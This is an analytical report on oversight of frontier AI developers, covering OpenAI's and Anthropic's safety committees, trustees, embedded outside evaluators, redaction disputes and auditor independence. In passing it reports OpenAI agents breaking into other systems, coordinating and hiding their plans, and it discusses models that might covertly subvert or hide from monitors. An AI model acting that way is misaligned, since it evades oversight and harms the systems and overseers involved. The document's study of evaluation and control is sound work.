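He kept his post as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This keeps his tie to OpenAI from influencing the government's tests, but the government also loses his help with them. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so the same expert has helped to oversee two competitors and worked for the government that tests both. Experts with his knowledge are scarce, and few of them have never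 worked with a developer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, because if the first year passes safely, the chance over the following two is about 11%, or nearly 6% a year. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

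He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His statement makes it harder for OpenAI to use his reputation as evidence that its models are safe. The committee does not yet meet his standard, because its proceedings are confidential.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

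The committee has the power to delay a release, but there is no public record of it doing so. Its members reportedly reviewed OpenAI's o1 model before its release in September 2024. When the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to say.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, and cited its researchers' concerns. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". We can't tell from the timing alone whether the committee asked for the delay, supported it or only heard about it.

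A committee with no known vetoes may still influence releases, because managers who expect it to refuse a model may fix the problem first or never ask for approval. But the public record would look the same if managers expected the committee to approve everything. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how many releases the committee reviewed, how often it set conditions and how often the company changed its plans as a result. OpenAI could publish those numbers every year without revealing anything confidential about a model.

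Some decisions are too urgent for any committee to make. After its agents broke into other systems in 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. For likely breaches of critical security limits, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A part-time committee can still check that such rules are strict enough and that staff follow them.

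The committee also cannot act on a danger that staff have not recognised. OpenAI's engineers did not understand the unauthorised traffic until July, so even an honest report to the committee in June might have left it out. Directors could reduce this problem by having their own technical staff, who could examine the logs without waiting for managers to say what was important.

### The trustees at Anthropic

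Anthropic's trustees have used their main power, which is to elect most of the company's directors. Their own backgrounds have changed considerably since 2023.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, the chair | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Security research; head of RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023–2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023–2026 |
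| Zach Robinson | Management of effective altruism charities | 2023–2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and public policy | Joined in January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

Only Shah remains of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Cuéllar seems to have left too. He was a trustee in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But when Stubbs joined in October, UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* named only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as the other trustees, and said Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies. Bernanke and Stubbs, two of the four trustees named, had joined in July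 or later, so they had little experience of overseeing the company.

Christiano is the only one of the nine who made his career in alignment research, and he left in 2024 to join the government. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though the newer trustees have useful experience. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Stubbs has also spent decades checking experimental results, and may well notice when a company concludes too much from a test.

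But a general sense of what counts as good evidence may not be enough. If Anthropic's managers argued that a model was safe because it had shown no sign of deception in tests, a trustee would need to know whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested. The trustees have the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which could help with such questions, but there is no public record of them doing so. This right is most useful to trustees who know enough to suspect a problem, so adding even one alignment researcher could make the Trust much more effective.

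The Trust is also not fully independent in choosing its members. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. This does not give the company a veto, and its managers may know good candidates, but they can also steer the trustees away from a critic without the public finding out.

### The directors and the safety and risk committee

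The Trust's most concrete achievement is that people with no financial interest in Anthropic have chosen most of the company's directors. Anthropic credits the trustees with appointing Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted Anthropic's announcement that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. The Trust had until 2027 to appoint a majority.

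Chris Liddell, a former White House official, must be the fourth appointee in that majority. The announcement of his appointment listed the other directors as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. With Narasimhan, the board had seven members. The Amodeis are founders and Razavi represented investors, which leaves only Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell to make up the four.

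All four have run or helped run large organisations, and none is known for work on AI safety. They may be good at asking whether managers have kept their promises, and Hastings and Kreps have enough experience of technology companies to recognise a weak excuse. They would find it harder to judge whether the promises were adequate.

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, KSL reported in October. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and comes from an industry where companies must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new drug. He will be familiar with expensive trials that end in a decision not to proceed. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. Neither could easily find a technical flaw in a Risk Report without help. OpenAI's committee has far more expertise in AI, while Anthropic's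 has the advantage that a body outside the company put both members on the board.

### Disagreements with management

There is no public record of a disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management. One could easily have arisen in February 2026, when the company withdrew its promise to pause. The board had to consult the trustees, who have not said publicly whether they supported the change, opposed it or asked for something in return. The public should know if they argued against it and lost, and if they agreed, their reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether the company had good grounds to break with its earlier policy.

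Trustees have a reasonable motive for keeping disagreements private. Managers may speak more openly to people who will not repeat what they hear, and a public quarrel could unsettle staff, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. But the Trust could wait some months and then publish a short account of the changes it had requested. At present, trustees who regularly improve Anthropic's decisions get no public credit for doing so.

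The Trust's position also depends on the people it oversees. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for its share listing, the founders can overrule the Trust only together with the employees. Anthropic distributes the employees' Class E shares almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity.

But the Trust is then weakest when founders and staff agree, which is when an outside check would be most useful. If Anthropic's employees sided with Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's did with Altman in 2023, they might be able to take away the trustees' power by a lawful vote, without threatening to resign.

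### What developers promise in writing

A company's safety framework should show what its directors and outside reviewers are supposed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored the frameworks on the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

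Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The table shows three of the governance criteria most relevant to outside experts and directors. It includes G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, because G42 had the highest score for external review.

| Company | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | External audit or review |
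|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 0% | 90% |

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for a board risk committee, and no other company scored above 25%. Yet Naver's overall score was 10%, the second lowest of the twelve. Its framework gives directors the final decision but has little detail on the tests and safeguards they should consider. It never specifies when a model is too dangerous, so a board committee cannot do much with it.

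The scores for external review also need careful interpretation. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures had made its models safe. G42 promised annual compliance audits and advice from outside experts. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which may have made a good score more likely, although the researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for each score.

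The study measures what companies wrote, so its scores reflect how detailed a company's document is rather than how careful the company is. The researchers mention that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on the model, despite promising in its framework to share test results. They also assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company has since replaced several times. Anthropic's 25% for a board risk committee therefore does not measure how well Narasimhan and Liddell are doing their jobs.

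All twelve companies' frameworks scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. Directors and trustees who relied on an outside evaluation therefore had no written assurance that they would see everything the evaluator had found.

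## What can outside evaluators do inside an AI company?

Trustees and committee members depend largely on what a company's managers show them. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can look for problems directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Both companies had let outsiders test their models for years, but the tests were usually short and done remotely.

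### From testing models to examining companies

In a typical test, an evaluator sends questions and tasks to a new model over the internet shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the results.

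A test like this reveals little about how the company itself uses the model, and the company may change the safeguards afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify the final safeguards on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed the fix. The decision to release the model stayed with OpenAI.

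Testing a finished model is also too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, as METR argued in January 2025. A year later, METR began to assess companies as well as single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers and examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The report considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. Evaluators can study an agent's abilities by testing the model, but to judge the safeguards they need to know how the company's systems work.

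According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days over three visits at OpenAI's offices, investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR's 91-page report included new details of how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. The public learned from that report and OpenAI's own that the attack had been much larger than OpenAI first disclosed.

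OpenAI limited the investigation to a single week of an incident that lasted about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Three people were on site for six days, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. With more time, the investigators could have checked more records by hand, though a company that runs thousands of agents produces more records than any team can read.

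### Scales of access and assurance

"Access" can mean anything from a login to a desk beside the engineers. In January 2026, researchers proposed three levels of access, partly because the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the company |
|---|---|---|
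| 1 | Send it inputs and read its outputs | Minimal |
| 2 | See some of its inner workings | Substantial |
| 3 | Examine its inner workings in full | Comprehensive |

The researchers treat time separately. An evaluator with full access for three days may well miss more than an evaluator with partial access for three months. The scale is also about testing a model, so an evaluator could reach the third level without learning whether the company follows its own safety rules.

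Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for an audit's conclusions. They recommend the lowest level, at which the auditor has limited time, as a baseline for frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously.

Extensive access may still provide little assurance. If a company chooses which training run an evaluator can examine, the evaluator cannot tell whether other runs had worse problems, even with complete access to that one. A company can also undermine a test by learning what is in it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind staff expected keeping prompts hidden to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

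### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess whether models were aligned during training. Sam Altman replied that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). Altman did not repeat the word "permanent" or the list of tasks, but the proposal he endorsed included both.

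Employee-level access is a demanding standard because employees can read internal discussions, ask colleagues questions without a manager choosing whom they meet, and notice problems they were not looking for. In October, METR said that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee working on similar questions.

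Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, and also arranged for METR to work inside Anthropic. Under terms that became public on 15 October, six METR researchers would use Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic could redact information in set categories but would have no veto over what they published. Homewood and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for compliance reviews, combining a large professional firm with an evaluator that understands AI.

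### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the work would also support its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Length and access | What it can publish |
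|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and alignment during training, under Amodei's pledge | Six people with internal tools; the pledge was for permanent, employee-level access | Its findings, with redactions only in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
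| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
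| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove any of these claims, which makes them more useful than a general statement that a model is safe.

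Apollo will see relevant code and data, and can query versions of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones it can interview.

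The rules on interviews are even stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, but the logs are missing and OpenAI will not confirm the failure. Apollo cannot report the failure, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

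METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in the same week, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", an allegation that a study of one run could not confirm or refute.

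Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit. Transluce may eventually look more closely at OpenAI's decisions. The two organizations intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which would cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

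These agreements do not give evaluators the same access as employees, since evaluators leave after six weeks and need approval for each staff member they speak to. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators will have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

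OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says longer-term arrangements will follow. Apollo likewise called its pilot a first step towards broader rights. Evaluators who can inspect training data, source code and unreleased models will learn much more than METR could from its remote test in June. The agreements therefore improve on OpenAI's earlier practice, but OpenAI should not claim that they fulfil Altman's promise.

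Developers have security reasons to introduce access gradually. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably want stronger precautions before giving the same organisation access to its most valuable secrets. That would justify supervised computers and a slow start, but not leaving the company's compliance with its own rules out of all four assessments.

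### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

The embedded programmes are too new to show much about whether evaluators influence a company. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide a longer record. The first, METR (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work or safeguards. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had published in February, along with Anthropic's revision of it.

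METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. It examined the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report arguing that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers was not close to automating research in AI or other fields. Opus 4.6 did too well on most existing tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

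METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a flaw in the survey's crucial question, which asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked equally reassuring whether every respondent thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

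Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought these follow-ups could have biased the results towards low risk, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

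METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing researchers. For example, people might choose the research direction while AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. A model could then fail Anthropic's test for automation and still cause the rapid progress the company was worried about.

METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. This evidence was largely missing from the report, which was meant to persuade the public.

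In May, METR expected a limited response from Anthropic, which would correct its description of the survey to make clear that one person had not answered directly. METR updated its review to reflect this, removing one significant objection and one minor one. It kept its other criticisms of the survey and the reasoning, and Anthropic did not change its conclusion.

METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, and there is no public record that it changed a decision about the model. METR began work on 6 March, when the model was public, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and published on 8 May. Nine weeks seems reasonable for a careful review, but a company that wants outside criticism to influence a release would have to share its evidence well beforehand.

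In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. The company was also noticeably less certain that the risk from automated research was low. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable, and even its best tests of research ability were no longer informative.

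The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a classifier, a system that screens for dangerous material. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on those weapons, and a good review of one section offers no assurance about the others.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic's arguments while accepting its conclusions. A company can accept that kind of criticism fairly easily, but it is much less clear what Anthropic would do if a reviewer judged the risk of a valuable model unacceptably high.

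### METR's study of faster research

On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had data on computing power and unreleased models, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, but METR got most of what it asked for.

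METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that number too.

An outsider could not have reached this result with public information alone. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became much clearer once METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

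The study also supports the objection METR raised in May. Staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. In its February argument, Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could replace researchers, and so paid too little attention to the kind of acceleration METR reported nine months later. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, even though it favoured METR's own conclusion.

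Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the framework, and announce new safety and security measures.

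Later that month Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run. The published study cannot have caused the delay, because the company had already mentioned one in its October filing to investors. METR was working inside the company at the time, so managers may have known of its findings, but Amodei did not give them as the reason. So far, METR has clearly influenced what the public knows about Anthropic and, to a small extent, what the company writes, but there is no proof that it has influenced the company's decisions.

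### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the May review or veto its publication. It did neither, and it allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way. Even an unused veto can affect a review, since a reviewer worried about it may soften criticism in advance. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR has also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. However, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's terms allowed METR to publish only a broad summary and barred it from disclosing redactions.

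The dispute over Anthropic's redactions was more serious. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That risk is a good reason to withhold details that would speed up research, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing text was removed for each reason.

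Mowshowitz would have preferred less redaction, but thought the cuts were worth accepting if the report could not have been published without them. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A less confrontational option would be for a second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, to read the whole report and publish an opinion on whether each redaction was necessary. The public would then no longer depend on Anthropic's judgement alone, without anything new being revealed to rivals.

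McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded programme. The programme's terms appear stricter, because Anthropic can redact only information in set categories. How much this matters depends on how broad the categories are. If one of them is "commercially sensitive information", it could cover most of what Anthropic removed in November.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

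Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

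OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what they had mentioned in their public letter, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach. OpenAI said it generally kept employment matters private.

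The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company's critics can still mishandle its secrets, and a developer must be able to dismiss people who do. But OpenAI has not shown that these three researchers did so, and their account of what it told them is specific enough for the company to answer. The researchers had addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could examine the evidence and state whether their contact with METR was part of the reason for their dismissal, without publishing anything confidential.

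Whatever the reason, the dismissals make an evaluator's work harder. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot easily tell which conversations are safe, so the most cautious response is to say little. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR was among the four evaluators in November. But all three regard the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the agreements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled that, in his last week, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. He had asked colleagues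 why the auditors had to negotiate for these, and nobody had a good answer.

### Evaluators cannot stop a training run

None of the published terms at Anthropic or OpenAI gives outside evaluators the authority to order a stop. Evaluators can warn the company, and most can eventually publish at least some of what they find, but the company's leaders decide whether to continue.

Suppose METR discovers, partway through OpenAI's largest training run, that the model is hiding its behaviour from the company's monitors. METR can tell the staff it works with, but if managers disagree about how serious the problem is, the run may be over before METR can publish. Evaluators would be more useful if they could take an urgent finding straight to the board and get an answer within days. At OpenAI, the finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee, although its known power is to delay a release,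 not to halt training.

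## What makes outside review independent, and what makes it binding?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators now working with them. Each company agreed to the terms and can decline to renew them, so evaluators who want to return have a reason to be lenient, however honest they are. Researchers have measured the effect of this incentive in other industries, and some of the best evidence comes from factories in India.

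### An experiment with environmental auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures pollution on three visits a year and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As formal safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work as an auditor. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the likely cost of doing the work properly, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

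Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
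- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

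Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

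Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the factory neither chose nor paid them. This suggests that the main problem was the incentives, not the auditors' character. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a generous fee does little good if nobody checks the readings, since the factory can still pay for a favourable report.

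This system is hard to apply to AI developers. A second engineer can measure the same factory chimney with the same instrument, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. A regulator could partly solve this by hiding a known flaw in a test model and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. Random assignment is also harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of similar audit firms.

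The most important difference is that the Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. The regulator often penalised factories when it had evidence against them. Duflo and colleagues think the factories reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An honest report about an AI developer usually goes to the developer and the public, and the public has no comparable way to make the developer act.

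### Company auditors, credit ratings and bank examiners

Other work for the same client can compromise a reviewer even more than the review fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

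The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a body to inspect and fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, wanted a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it.

Credit ratings provide evidence beyond a single scandal. A company that issues debt typically pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the internal monitoring team judged investments more accurately than the team closer to the customers. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

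AI evaluators have more room for lenient judgement than financial auditors. An auditor can compare invoices with bank statements and apply written accounting rules, while an evaluator has to predict how a model will behave in situations that have not yet occurred. A specialist evaluator may also depend more on each client than an accounting firm with thousands of clients does, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

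A reviewer can lose independence without taking a client's money, as bank examiners can. Examiners from public agencies work inside large American banks, sometimes for years, and the bank neither chooses them nor sets their pay. They can still become "captured", which means they come to see problems the way the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that examiners deferred too readily to banks and that the New York Fed's culture discouraged them from speaking up.

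Three years later the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, its examiner at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding critical of the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. Her case and Beim's interviews show how capture can happen, but not how common it is.

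Embedded AI evaluators may be more vulnerable to capture than Gujarat's auditors, who spent about three days a year at each factory. Evaluators with permanent access will share offices, lunches and technical assumptions with the people they assess, and many could later take jobs at the company. Regular rotation would help, but each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. The comparison with banks is also limited, because even a timid bank examiner represents an agency that can give orders, so the bank has reason to cooperate before the agency issues one.

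### Are Accenture and METR independent?

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
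- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

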